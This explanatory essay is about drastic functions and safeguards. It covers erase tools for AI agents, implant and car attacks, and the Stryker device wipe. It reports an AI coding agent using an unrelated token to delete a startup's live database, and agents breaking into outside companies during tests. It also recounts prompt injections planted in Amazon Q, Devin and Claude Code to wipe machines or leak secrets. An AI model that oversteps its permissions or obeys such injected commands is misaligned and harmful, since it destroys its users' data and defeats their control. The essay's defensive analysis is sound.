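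These are estimates from volunteers, so they aren't accurate to the decimal place. But the people who disable these safeguards are often the ones whose fingers they protect. IT staff have less at stake personally when they skip an approval step, so I expect them to skip it at least as readily.

Defenders reply that owners can find and correct decay in the safeguards. DGUV's survey gives this some support. Where superiors tolerated the bypassing of safeguards, respondents estimated that it affected 33% of machines, against 22.9% where superiors did not. The estimated share of machines with permanently disabled safeguards was 10.9%, against 5.7%. Firms that tolerate bypassing may differ in other ways, and 22.9% is still high. The survey also suggests choosing guards that people don't mind using.

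Auditing the erase tool would take little effort. Every few months, someone could submit a request with one approval missing and see whether the service refuses it. Ordinary drills tend to miss a failure to refuse, because they check that the function works when it should, and a lock set to zeros passes that test. The auditor also needs access and a superior who wants to know the result. Anyone who read the Minuteman checklist could have found the problem in minutes, yet McNamara, who had ordered the locks, learned of it only in 2004.

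A guard that works only part of the time can still be worth having. Suppose the office's two-approver rule is out of action 27% of the time, as in the factories. If attacks come at random moments, a is about 0.27 × 1% + 0.73 × 0.04%, or 0.3%, and a × H is $2,400 a year, compared with $8,000 without the rule and $320 if it is always in force. But an attacker who is already inside the network and can see when the rule is off can wait for that moment, and then a is close to 1% again.

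## The view that the danger lies in general-purpose power, not in special functions

If the office agent also holds an administrator's login for the laptops, an attacker can bypass the two approvers by making the agent delete the files with ordinary commands. Some security researchers therefore worry less about drastic functions than about general-purpose power, meaning tools and skills that can be used for almost any purpose, including harmful ones.

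### One mechanism, useful and harmful

When a driver brakes hard and a wheel locks, the tyre slides and the car stops responding to the steering. An antilock system prevents this by briefly and repeatedly releasing the brake on that wheel. The system therefore needs a computer that can release the brakes while the driver is pressing the pedal, though that ability would look alarming on a list of functions. Parking assistance likewise needs a motor that can turn the steering wheel under a computer's control.

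*A Survey of Remote Automotive Attack Surfaces* (Valasek and Miller, 2014) explains how this helps an attacker. A car has between 20 and 100 small computers that exchange messages over an internal network. An intruder who takes over one with a radio connection usually has to get messages through to the computers that control steering and brakes, and then make those computers do something dangerous. Driver-assistance features can make that last step much easier. Making a Toyota Prius brake required no software flaw, because its designers had built the collision-prevention system to stop the car when certain messages arrived.

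But a useful action rarely needs everything its mechanism can do. Valasek and Miller found that some cars accept parking commands only at very low speed, and that some lane-keeping systems allow only small movements of the wheel. The speed limit on parking commands hardly inconveniences the owner, since nobody parks at motorway speed. The same limit would ruin collision braking, which has to work when the car is going fast.

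Whether the car has the feature at all also matters. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues write in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* that steering was one of the last parts of the car outside computer control in 2011, except in some models with semi-automatic parking. If no motor takes steering commands from the network, an intruder can't steer the car by sending them. Valasek and Miller conclude about such features that attacks are "likely easier in their presence than in their absence", although they judged most of the cars from technical documents without attacking them. A carmaker can't offer parking assistance without computer-controlled steering, but it can leave out both, which would give some protection.

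### What an agent with a command line can already do

An agent can delete a database without having a dedicated deletion tool. In April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 encountered a login problem during a routine task for a startup, PocketOS. It searched the files, found an access token unrelated to the task, and used curl, a general program for sending web requests, to instruct the hosting company, Railway, to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes the founder, Jer Crane, who says the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains and had no idea that it could also delete data.

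Attackers can use general tools in the same way. In July 2025 a hacker planted instructions in Amazon Q, a coding assistant, and Amazon shipped them to users in an official update. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* quotes the text, which told the assistant that it had "access to filesystem tools and bash" (a command line) and should return the computer to a near-factory state. The instructions also covered cloud storage, servers and user accounts, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). The hacker didn't have to add a wipe function, because the assistant already had the file tools and command line it needs for normal programming work.

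A browser gives an agent similar reach, since the agent can pay, publish or delete on any site where its user is logged in. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, notes that a single tool may let an agent run any command the user could run, which makes a tool's safety very hard to judge. Rescorla advises assuming that the model is as malicious as possible. Under that assumption, the damage it can do depends mainly on what its owner has connected it to.

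Least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a task needs, is hard to apply to an AI agent. It is feasible for a phone app because the developer wrote the app for a fixed set of tasks and can list the permissions they require, and a reviewer can compare the list with the code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that with a language model "there is no program" to examine. The model "represents all possible programs at once", because it can carry out whatever task somebody describes to it. All possible programs together might need every permission, and in practice an agent typically gets every available tool whether or not the task calls for it. There is also no developer to write the policy for a particular task, only a user who may know nothing about security.

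Tools that sound harmless can also do harm. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Devin, a coding agent whose expose_port tool let it put a test version of a website online. A malicious web page got Devin to start a server containing all its files and then publish it with that tool. In another attack, hidden instructions made the coding agent Claude Code read secret keys and send them out with ping, a command that checks whether another computer is reachable. Claude Code put the keys in the address that ping looked up. It required a person's approval for many commands that could send data out, but its developers had let ping run without approval.

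### Skills that serve both sides

Developers can withhold a tool more easily than a skill. For example, people have to find a flaw in a program before they can either repair or exploit it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it wrote that the capabilities that make such models dangerous in the wrong hands also make them "invaluable for finding and fixing flaws". The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

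In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the model as general-purpose and "strikingly capable" at security tasks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic didn't train it on such tasks, and the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. A developer who wanted to leave the skill out would therefore have had no separate training to drop. Anthropic instead restricted access to the model, giving it to a dozen or so large partners and more than 40 other organisations so they could repair their software first.

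Attack and defence overlap only partly, because a defender who knows where a flaw is can often fix it without building a working attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, treat finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. They say that Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws worried them less than its ability to turn flaws into attacks and chain these together. Defenders also have some use for the second skill, for example to prove that a flaw is serious, but attackers need it more.

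Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find software flaws, but Rescorla expects attackers to benefit more for some time because they can exploit a flaw before everyone has installed the repair. Mozilla reported that Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, but Mozilla had early access to the model and most software makers did not. Rescorla also thinks it is too late to keep such skills from attackers, since models that anyone can download have already shown similar skills.

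### Counting what an agent can reach

If this view is right, a list of an agent's tools is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Iyer and Babu's scale gives an irreversible tool a weight of 4, so a command line would score the same as a tool that only deletes one kind of file. An auditor would do better to list the files, accounts, machines and money that the agent can affect by any means.

Those routes can run through other agents. Suppose the office's mail agent can't erase anything but can write support tickets. A second agent reads the tickets and resets passwords, and a third reads them and orders erasures. Each permission looks reasonable by itself, yet a hostile email might lead to an erasure if the mail agent turns it into a ticket. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) defines an agent's effective autonomy as its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can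 influence, directly or through a chain. One agent can influence another if it writes something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. To keep the number of links manageable, the company ignores those between agents whose resources are closer together in the organisation than a set threshold.

The mail agent's effective autonomy then includes resetting passwords and erasing laptops. Parisel acknowledges that this is deliberately pessimistic, because an action counts even if the agent in between would refuse to pass the request on. Parisel applies the method to an invented company and doesn't test whether it predicts real attacks.

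An agent's reach is also harder to list than its tools. PocketOS would have left the database off its list because it believed the token worked only for domains. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway admits that its process for creating tokens made it easy to end up with one for the whole account when a narrower one would have been enough. An agent that is good at finding flaws may also reach systems that nobody connected it to, as happened in 2026 when several developers' agents broke into outside companies during tests.

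### Erasing 80,000 computers

Railway's account also contains evidence against the view that special functions hardly matter. The agent used general tools to reach Railway, but a dedicated command, volumeDelete, destroyed the volume in one call. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports Crane's complaint that the call also removed the backups and required no confirmation. Railway says the backups only appeared to be gone, and it later recovered all the data from copies it kept elsewhere.

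A dedicated command matters more when there are many targets. The table compares two ways of erasing 80,000 computers, about the number in a real attack on one company's device-management service.

| Step | One at a time | From a central console |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the computers | The attacker maps the network and looks for each machine, including those in employees' homes | The console already lists them |
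| Getting authority | The attacker needs administrator rights on every machine, through stolen passwords or software flaws | One login is enough, because every machine already obeys the console |
| Giving the order | The attacker runs a command that suits each operating system | The attacker selects the machines and confirms |
| Machines that are offline | The attacker has to come back later | The console can hold the order until they reconnect |

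Suppose an attacker needs five minutes to erase each machine by hand. Erasing all 80,000 would take 400,000 minutes, or about nine months of nonstop work. If the company's staff notice after three hours and cut off access, the attacker has erased 36. A script that works on 100 machines at a time would have erased 3,600. With the console, the attacker may have sent the order to all 80,000 before anyone notices.

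The console saves an attacker effort, but that advantage is probably shrinking, because an attacker who can't write a deletion script can now ask a language model for one. The console also provides authority over the machines, which an attacker doesn't get just by knowing how to erase them. The company gave the console that authority when it enrolled each machine, so whoever steals the console login gets 80,000 permissions that they would otherwise have to obtain separately.

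This authority can come from functions other than the erase command. Many management consoles can also install software on every machine, and an attacker with that power could send out a deletion script instead. The Amazon Q attack similarly used an update channel, with no wipe function involved. SC Media puts the extension's installations at more than 964,000, far more than the 80,000 in the table. But to erase anything, each copy of the assistant would have had to follow the instructions and have the necessary permissions on its user's machine. The hacker says the instructions were never meant to work, so the episode shows how far such a channel reaches but very little about how many machines an attacker could have erased.

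A dedicated command can also make a system easier to defend, because its owner can add a safeguard in one place. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but volumeDelete took effect at once. After the incident, Railway added the same delay to the command. An agent with the same token and curl program can still start a deletion, but the user now has two days to cancel it. It is much harder to delay everything that someone can type into a command line.

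### When the erase tool adds harm

H in the cost-benefit test is a difference:

H = harm with the function − harm without it

The harm with the office's erase tool is $800,000, or $2,000 for each of the 400 laptops. Without the tool, the harm depends on the agent's other permissions.

If the agent can already run any command on all the laptops at once, H is near zero. But if 20 laptops are switched off, a script would miss them and a stored erase order would not. H is then 20 × $2,000, or $40,000, and with a 1% yearly chance of attack, the tool adds an expected loss of $400 a year.

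If the agent can only read mail and draft replies, the attacker can't affect the laptops without the tool. H is the full $800,000, which gives the $8,000 a year in the original calculation.

The tool greatly increases the possible damage even if the agent can already log in to any laptop, but only one at a time. This is easy to miss because, given enough time, the agent could erase every laptop without the tool. If each laptop takes five minutes and staff notice after three hours, an attacker without the tool would erase 36 laptops and do $72,000 of damage. H is therefore $728,000, almost as much as for the agent with no access.

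Even when H is near zero, the office could lose nearly the whole $800,000 with or without the tool. If it replaces the agent's administrator login with an erase tool capped at one laptop a day, an attacker can do only about $6,000 of damage. The office is then much safer, even though the agent has gained a drastic function, because it has lost a general one. If the office removes the login but puts no limit on the erase tool, H goes back up to $800,000.

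## Test and service functions in medical implants and cars

Doctors and technicians have had access to drastic functions like the erase tool for decades. A cardiologist can command an implanted defibrillator to stop treating its patient, and a factory tester can command a car to release its brakes. Both have good reasons to do so, but the same commands would be dangerous coming from anyone else. Researchers have spent almost twenty years investigating who else can send them.

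### Replaying a doctor's commands

An implantable cardioverter defibrillator (ICD) is a battery-powered device that a surgeon places below the collarbone, with wires running to the heart. It can pace a slow heart with small pulses or stop a dangerous rhythm with a large shock. Doctors adjust it by radio with an external unit called a programmer, so the patient doesn't need another operation.

In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues tested a Medtronic defibrillator in 2008, five years after the model reached the US market. They used a nearby antenna and a software radio, a general-purpose radio controlled by a computer program, to record signals from the defibrillator and its external programmer. To work out the encoding, they stored a patient name made up of the letter A and looked for it in the recordings. Neither device encrypted the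 patient data, so the name, date of birth and medical history were readable.

Then they switched off the programmer and replayed its recorded commands to the ICD. A replay attack like this needs only a partial understanding of the radio protocol, because the attacker repeats a genuine command instead of composing one. They looped each recording, often for several minutes, then checked whether anything had changed. Changing the stored patient name took ten replays on average. After 24 replays of another recording, all the ICD's therapies were off, and it would no longer have responded to a dangerous heart rhythm.

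The most drastic command was part of a test. During implant surgery, doctors commonly induce ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart pumps almost no blood, to check that the new ICD can detect and stop it. The ICD has a mode that induces the fibrillation by delivering a shock of about one joule at a precise point in the heartbeat. Cardiologists stand by in case the ICD fails to treat it.

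Halperin and colleagues connected a resistor where the heart would be and measured the shock. It peaked at 138.4 volts on average when the real programmer sent the command and at 137.7 volts when they replayed the recorded command. At least three of their 30 replays worked. The ICD also delivered the shock with all therapies switched off, when it would have left the fibrillation untreated.

Medtronic designed the programmer's screens to make it hard for a doctor to order a shock by accident while the therapies are off. But the ICD itself didn't check whether they were on, so a radio that bypassed the programmer also bypassed the safeguard. Halperin and colleagues propose a general rule that if the only medical reason for a test is to check some property of a device, the device should refuse to run the test unless that property is enabled. Most safeguards make a function less available in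 an emergency, but this one wouldn't, because no doctor needs to test therapies that are off. The office would have the same weakness as the ICD if its mail agent asked for confirmation before each erasure but the device-management service accepted any correctly formatted order.

The programmer's handpiece also contains a magnet, which closes a switch inside the ICD. If the ICD had accepted commands only near a magnet, the switch would have been a crude interlock, since someone would have had to hold a magnet close to the patient's chest. Halperin and colleagues tried every replay with and without a magnet, and the magnet made no difference.

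These were bench tests on a single ICD model. With an amplifier, the replays worked across several centimetres of air, and the researchers did not test longer distances. They replayed each recording only to the ICD it came from, so they did not show that a recording made near one patient would work on another. An attacker with a commercial programmer wouldn't need a recording, and the programmers the researchers examined had no technical barrier to unauthorised use.

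### Letting an unknown doctor in

The usual fix would be a secret key, so that the ICD accepts commands only from programmers that hold it. But a patient may collapse far from home and need the ICD adjusted by a doctor they have never met. If that doctor lacks the key, the protection blocks treatment. If every hospital, clinic and ambulance holds the same key, a thief has many places to steal it from, and a stolen key is hard to cancel because the implant is never online. Feaver's always/never dilemma therefore applies to ICDs as well.

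Cryptography also uses power, so an attacker could drain the battery by making repeated false login attempts. The patient would then need surgery to replace it. Halperin and colleagues therefore built three prototype defences that take no energy from the battery and run instead on energy harvested from the radio signal of whoever is trying to connect.

One prototype is an alarm that chirps when someone communicates with the implant. To imitate a patient, the researchers put it under a centimetre of bacon, with four centimetres of minced beef below, and could easily hear it from a metre away. The alarm doesn't block access to the implant, so it can't lock out an emergency doctor, but it helps only if the patient is conscious and can move away or object.

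Another prototype does block strangers. Every genuine programmer holds a master key, K<sub>M</sub>, and each implant has a serial number, I, and its own key:

K = f(K<sub>M</sub>, I)

The function f produces keys that look random to anyone without the master key. When a programmer asks to connect, the implant sends its serial number and a fresh random number, N. The programmer works out K and replies with

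R = RC5(K, N)

where RC5 is a cipher. The implant does the same calculation and accepts the programmer only if the answers match. A replayed answer fails because N is different the next time. The prototype managed the cipher on harvested energy, but it used a fixed N, so it tested the power supply more than the protocol. It also leaves the problem of the shared master key unsolved, as Halperin and colleagues acknowledge.

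Their remaining idea works better in emergencies because a doctor needs only contact with the patient, not an account or a key from the manufacturer. The implant generates a new key for each session and sends it as a quiet buzz, which a microphone can pick up only if it touches the patient's body near the implant. Sending a 128-bit key takes 0.4 seconds, and the patient can feel the buzz. Halperin and colleagues warn that an eavesdropper might still pick up electrical emissions from the part that makes the sound.

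Requiring physical presence works much better for an implant than for a stolen laptop, since a doctor treating an emergency is already beside the patient. The researchers did not build any of the three defences into a real ICD.

### Insulin pumps and the pacemaker recall

An insulin pump's ordinary function is dangerous because a pump that can deliver insulin can deliver too much. Designers can't leave this function out, so they can only decide who may request a dose and how. In 2011 Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, showed that he could send unauthorised commands to his own pump by radio.

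The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has since issued several warnings, listed on its *Cybersecurity* page. In 2019 it recommended that patients replace certain Medtronic pumps with better protected models. In 2022 it warned that someone nearby could make another series of Medtronic pumps deliver too much or too little insulin. The attacker would have to gain access during the short time when the patient is pairing the pump with another component, such as a glucose meter.

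The best-known pacemaker case began in August 2016, when Muddy Waters, an investment firm that profits when share prices fall, published a report on security flaws in implants made by St. Jude Medical. The company disputed the claims and sued for defamation, according to The Washington Times (2017). A year later its new owner, Abbott, recalled pacemakers that about 465,000 Americans were carrying. The recall consisted of a software update, so nobody had to have a pacemaker removed. Josh Corman of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says in Nextgov/FCW's *FDA alerts on pacemaker recall for cyber flaw* (2017) that it was the first such recall to affect implanted devices.

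Unlike the 2003 ICD, these pacemakers tried to verify who was sending commands. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) explains that a skilled attacker within radio range could bypass the check and change the settings, or drain the battery by repeatedly waking the radio. Abbott's update protected against repeated wake-ups and limited the commands that anyone could send by radio, so part of the fix was to leave functions out.

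The update that fixed the flaws took about three minutes in a clinic, but it could erase a pacemaker's settings or, very rarely, stop the device from working. The FDA's 2017 notice put the rate of complete loss of function at 0.003%, based on earlier updates. At that rate, about 14 pacemakers would have failed if all 465,000 patients had accepted the update. The American Hospital Association (2017) reported no known harm to any patient from the flaws themselves. The FDA and Abbott left the decision to doctors and patients, and Abbott's advisers suggested that people who depend on their pacemaker have the update where staff could quickly replace the device. A manufacturer that builds in the same guard before the device is implanted avoids the risk of updating it later.

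Researchers are still finding pacemakers without such guards. *Security Testing of the Pacemaker Ecosystem* (Bour, 2020) recounts that Marie Moe, a security researcher who relies on a pacemaker, began studying the manufacturer Biotronik's devices in 2015. In 2026 she and two colleagues reported that one Biotronik model accepted new settings and even new software without authentication (Laskov, 2026, *Hacking a Biotronik cardiac pacemaker*). They demonstrated some attacks from close range. *NTNU-studenter avslørte sikkerhetshull i pacemaker* (Jørgenrud, 2026) reports that students at a Norwegian university ran code of their choosing on a pacemaker. This ability is more general than any test function, and an attacker who has it doesn't need the manufacturer to have built a dangerous command.

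### Has anyone been hurt?

The FDA's list of alerts runs from 2013 to January 2025. In each case, the FDA says it is not aware of any injuries or deaths from a cybersecurity incident, or of anyone deliberately targeting a device in clinical use. It also says attackers could harm patients if the flaws go unrepaired. Since March 2023, a US law has set cybersecurity requirements for new connected devices, and the FDA issues guidance on what evidence manufacturers should submit before they can sell one. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes the latest version of that guidance, from February 2026, as a minor revision.

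Attacks may have happened without the FDA being aware of them. It depends largely on reports from manufacturers, hospitals and patients, and if someone with heart disease dies of an abnormal rhythm, few doctors would suspect a hacker. Still, more than eleven years of alerts without a known victim suggest that such attacks are rare, if they happen at all.

Control Global's *Medical device control system cyber incidents have injured and killed people* includes faults with no attacker involved, although its title may suggest otherwise. In one, a command to stop a medical pump could stay queued while the pump was disconnected, then stop the pump if it was running when it reconnected. No alarm warned the user that the command was waiting. Two people were injured. In the cost-benefit test, those injuries count towards m, the harm from mistakes, rather than a × H. For implants and pumps, mistakes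 have so far caused more documented harm than attackers have.

### Overrides meant for the factory

Karl Koscher, Alexei Czeskis and colleagues tested the security of cars in *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), as Halperin and colleagues had done with implants. They bought two 2009 cars of the same make and model and connected a laptop to the diagnostic port, a socket that US law requires and mechanics use for routine service.

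The cars' computers offered a diagnostic service called DeviceControl, which let a technician override a component's normal behavior, for example to check that the part responds. Some overrides would be unsafe on the road but are needed for tests during manufacturing, so they stay in the finished car.

The technical standard behind the service provided two guards. Components were supposed to refuse an override in unsafe conditions, and the standard's own example was a request to release the brakes while the car is moving. A factory tester who needed an unsafe override could unlock it with a key. These keys were 16 bits long, which allows only 65,536 possibilities, the same number as the checksum that Blaze defeated in the Clipper chip. The computers accepted a guess every ten seconds, so trying every key would take

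65,536 × 10 seconds = 655,360 seconds

or a little over seven and a half days. On average, an attacker would find the key in half that time. Nobody is likely to sit in a stranger's car with a laptop for a week, but malicious software inside one of the car's computers could work through the keys whenever the car was on.

The researchers often didn't need a key, because some of the unsafe overrides ran without authentication and the components did not implement the interlocks that the standard required. On a closed runway, the researchers released the brakes of a moving car, and the driver could not stop it by pressing the pedal. They also put the engine's computer into its software-update mode while the car was being driven, which shut off the engine. Under the standard, the computer should not enter this mode while the engine is running.

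The people who wrote the standard foresaw the danger and specified a sensible guard, but the cars were sold without it. Checkoway and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, describe how such an omission can go unnoticed. Carmakers buy finished components from suppliers and often never see the source code. Each supplier tests its own part against the specification, and the carmaker has trouble finding problems that appear only when the parts work together. Still, testing whether the car refused the command would have been easy. Someone could have raised the car on jack stands, set the wheels spinning and sent the command to release the brakes.

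Removing DeviceControl would not have made these cars safe, because an intruder on the internal network could also replace the software in some of the computers, which gives much more general power than any override. But writing working brake software takes much more skill and time than sending one message that the manufacturer has already defined. DeviceControl therefore adds to H by letting the attacker do the harm much faster, as the erase tool does for an agent that can log in to only one laptop at a time.

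### Getting in without a cable

Critics of the 2010 experiments objected that anyone who can plug a laptop into a car can also cut its brake lines. Checkoway and colleagues responded in 2011 by attacking a mass-produced sedan without connecting to its diagnostic port themselves. They found several ways in, each of which gave them control of all the car's computerised systems.

The researchers started with the mechanics' equipment. Dealers connected cars to a diagnostic unit that accepted commands from any computer on the same Wi-Fi network, without a login. The researchers wrote a program that took over one of these units, spread to others within range and infected every car a mechanic plugged in.

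The CD player had a service function that the carmaker probably didn't know about. If a disc contained a file with a particular name, the player showed a cryptic message and then replaced its own software unless the user pressed the right button. The carmaker updated the player by another method, so this function was apparently left over from the supplier's earlier work. Like the unused wiretapping code in Vodafone's switches, it was useful only to an intruder. The researchers also made a song file that played normally on a PC but, when played in the car, sent commands to the brakes, engine or any other part.

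The other two routes were conveniences for the driver. An infected phone could attack the car over Bluetooth. The car also had its own mobile phone connection, which let it call for help after a crash, and the researchers could take over the car by calling its number. The car was supposed to check that the caller was the manufacturer's call centre, but it accepted certain wrong answers to about one in every 256 challenges, so the researchers kept calling until a call got through. In one version, they played the attack from an iPod into an office phone.

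The DeviceControl service function increased the harm an intruder could do, and the diagnostic unit and the CD update gave intruders ways in. The diagnostic port can give them others, because people also plug in small internet-connected devices made by other companies. Ian Foster tested some of these devices and found that security was often "an afterthought, if existent at all", according to his biography in *Exploring Controller Area Networks* (Foster and Koscher, 2015).

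### The Jeep and the Subaru portal

In July 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee from a laptop miles away while a journalist from *Wired* was driving it on a motorway. They got in through the entertainment system's mobile phone connection and cut the transmission, so that pressing the accelerator did nothing. Later, in a car park, they disabled the brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles for a software update, which it posted to owners on USB sticks. Sprint, its mobile network partner, also blocked the attackers' route, which protected cars whose owners never used the stick.

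The Jeep had some of the interlocks that the 2009 cars lacked. Miller and Valasek could disable the brakes only at low speed and turn the steering wheel only in reverse, which probably made the attack much less deadly. A year later, with a laptop plugged into the same model, they got around some of these limits and turned the wheel at speed. They could do this because the interlocks relied on messages that an attacker could forge or block.

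More recently, researchers have looked for flaws in carmakers' websites. In January 2025 Sam Curry and Shubham Shah described a flaw in a website where Subaru employees managed the company's Starlink connected-car service. They took over an employee's account through a faulty password reset. From that account they could locate, lock, unlock and remotely start Subarus across the United States, Canada and Japan, and see where each car had been over the past year. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day.

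None of these commands releases the brakes of a moving car, so the harm per car is lower than with DeviceControl. But Curry and Shah didn't have to break into any car, because every connected Subaru already accepted commands from the website. In this respect the website resembles the console that can erase 80,000 computers. Least privilege would have helped as well. Subaru says employees need locations to direct emergency services to a crash, but that requires only the car's current location, not its location history.

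### Why criminals have mostly done something else

Researchers did all the car experiments described so far on their own cars or with the owner's consent. In 2011 Checkoway and colleagues knew of no real attacks. They considered it highly speculative that terrorists would disable the brakes of many cars at once, and expected thieves and spies to have better reasons to attack cars. To show that theft was feasible, they made their test car unlock its doors, start its engine and bypass its anti-theft system so that an accomplice could drive it.

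They were roughly right about theft, although thieves found easier methods. In 2016 police in Houston arrested two men suspected of stealing more than 100 vehicles, mostly Jeeps and Dodges, by plugging in a laptop and registering a new key with dealer software, a service function meant for owners who have lost their keys. Other thieves have pulled away a headlight to reach the car's internal network and sent a false message that the right key was present. No criminal is publicly known to have caused a crash by remotely releasing a car's brakes.

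Range explains part of the difference. A car thief has to be next to the car anyway, so needing a cable is little hindrance. Someone who wants to harm a patient through an ICD like the one from 2003 would have to keep an antenna within centimetres of the patient's chest, perhaps for several minutes, and a person that close has simpler ways to do harm. An interviewee in the BBC's *Could hackers break my heart via my pacemaker?* calls the risk purely theoretical, because the only serious attempt he had seen took a team two days, at a distance of 20 centimetres, and cost about $30,000. The distance supports his view better than the cost does, because most of the money would have gone on working out how to attack the device, and a second attacker who learned the method wouldn't have to pay for that again.

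Scale matters because a method that works on only one victim at a time is rarely worth the effort to develop. The ICD replays, the cable in the diagnostic port and the headlight trick all have this limit. The Jeep and Subaru attacks could reach many cars, and both companies responded quickly.

The most important factor is probably motive. A stolen car is worth thousands of dollars, while a stopped pacemaker is worth nothing to most criminals. The clearest attempt to make money from the St. Jude flaws was the investment firm's bet on the share price, which didn't require attacking a patient. Criminals who want money from the medical industry can attack its office computers instead. Posttoday (2026), a Thai news site, reports that at least ten medical-device companies were attacked in 2026, with system failures, leaked health data and some disruption to treatment. News items in the American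 Hospital Association's *FDA warns of cybersecurity vulnerabilities in medical devices* mention a cyber incident on 25 August that disrupted remote monitoring at Boston Scientific, a large manufacturer, until early September.

A longer range can give attackers more motive, however, and designers control the range. Halperin and colleagues noted in 2008 that newer ICDs were adding a second radio band with a longer range, partly so that a monitor at home could collect data while the patient slept. Reading data from across a bedroom helps the patient and is of little use to an attacker. If the same connection, or the company's servers behind it, could also change the therapy, one intruder might be able to threaten thousands of patients at once and demand a ransom. A manufacturer can avoid most of that risk by allowing readings from a distance but accepting new settings only from a device that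 touches the patient.

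## Remote wiping, remote disabling and industrial shutdown systems

Criminals gain little from stopping a stranger's pacemaker, but some attackers want to do damage for its own sake, and they can do it with a tool meant to protect lost laptops. On 11 March 2026, intruders erased tens of thousands of laptops and phones at Stryker, an American company that makes surgical robots, implants and hospital beds. They used the company's own account with Microsoft Intune, a service that lets an IT department control all its devices from one web page.

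### Three hours at Stryker

The most detailed account comes from an unnamed source, who told BleepingComputer that the intruders took over an administrator's account and used it to create another with the role of Global Administrator, the most powerful role in a company's Microsoft system (Paganini, 2026, *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*). Between 5 and 8 a.m. UTC, they used Intune to wipe nearly 80,000 devices, or about 440 a minute. Analysts quoted in *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* (McCann, 2026) stress that the intruders used an administrator's access rather than breaking into Intune itself, and the wipe command worked as Microsoft had designed it.

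Handala, the group that claimed the attack, gave a much higher figure of more than 200,000 servers, phones and other systems. It also claimed to have shut Stryker's offices in 79 countries, but Krebs on Security (2026) found that the company's website listed 56,000 employees in only 61 countries. Handala's figure would mean that Stryker lost more than three devices per employee. The lower figure of 80,000 works out at about 1.4 per employee, which is easier to believe. Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, later told investors that the attack had wiped 40,000 laptops, according to MedTech Dive. That is compatible with the lower figure if the other devices were mostly phones and tablets. Some later reports still state the 200,000 figure as fact.

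Some of the phones belonged to employees. An Irish newspaper quoted a worker who said that anyone with Microsoft Outlook on a personal phone had lost everything on it. Companies often require staff to enrol their own phones in the management service before they can read work email on them. Intune also has a milder command, "retire", which removes the company's data but leaves the owner's photos. A company rarely needs more than that on a phone it doesn't own.

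Stryker initially reported finding no malicious software. On 23 March it corrected this in its *Customer Updates* (2026), saying that the intruders had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity, though the file could not spread. Intune's own command still appears to have erased the devices. This kind of attack is hard for antivirus software to stop because every device is already set up to accept commands from Intune.

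The Justice Department says Iran's intelligence ministry runs the website on which Handala claimed the attack. Handala called the attack retaliation for a missile strike on an Iranian school. Erasing the files was enough for that purpose, because retaliation doesn't require selling anything or collecting a ransom.

### What happened in the hospitals

Stryker's medical products kept working, but its ordering, shipping and manufacturing stopped for weeks and did not fully recover until the first week of April. Becker's, citing Bloomberg, describes two resulting delays in *Stryker cyberattack delayed some orthopedic cases*. Surgeons in Boston postponed a hip operation after staff had prepared the patient, because a Stryker representative couldn't deliver a bone-graft kit. A child who needed a custom skull implant had to wait until April because the implant was stuck abroad.

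The evidence is mixed on whether the attack disrupted emergency care. Ambulance crews in Maryland use a Stryker system called Lifenet to send heart readings ahead to the hospital. On the day of the attack, the state's emergency medical agency reported that Lifenet was not working in most of the state and told crews to describe the readings by radio. The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran’s Ministry of Intelligence* quotes prosecutors who say the attack "in some cases interfered with the delivery of emergency medical care" in Maryland. But the agency's spokesman told Lyngaas, in *Pro-Iran hackers claim cyberattack on major US medical device maker*, that patient care was not affected and that paramedics routinely describe readings aloud. Stryker says Lifenet never stopped working and that some users paused it as a precaution.

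Both sides could be partly right. Prosecutors also say that some hospitals cut their connections to Stryker because they feared being next, and a hospital that disconnects a working system loses the use of it too. This kind of harm belongs in H in the cost-benefit test, although it falls on people who had no say in whether Stryker should have a wipe command. A builder who counts only its own losses will therefore set H too low.

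Stryker's losses are hard to state precisely. At the $2,000 a laptop assumed for the office, 80,000 devices would come to $160 million. An analyst at RBC Capital Markets calculated that first-quarter sales fell about $317 million short of forecasts, but the company expected to make up the difference later in the year.

### A second administrator

Official advice came within a week. Microsoft (2026) published guidance on 14 March, and CISA (2026) endorsed it four days later. They recommend least privilege, which limits each administrator to the commands and devices they need, along with phishing-resistant sign-in and two-person approval for wipes.

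Microsoft enforces this rule on commands from other software as well as those from the web page, because an intruder could otherwise get around it by writing a short program. The guidance extends approval to changes in administrators' roles and to scripts, which an intruder could otherwise use to do the erasing.

Microsoft had offered second approval for wipes since May 2025, but customers had to turn it on. It explained that such commands can cause trouble "if initiated by mistake or by malicious intent". Health-ISAC is a group through which health organisations share security warnings. Its *Best Practices* (2026) advises members to require a second approver by default for every destructive command.

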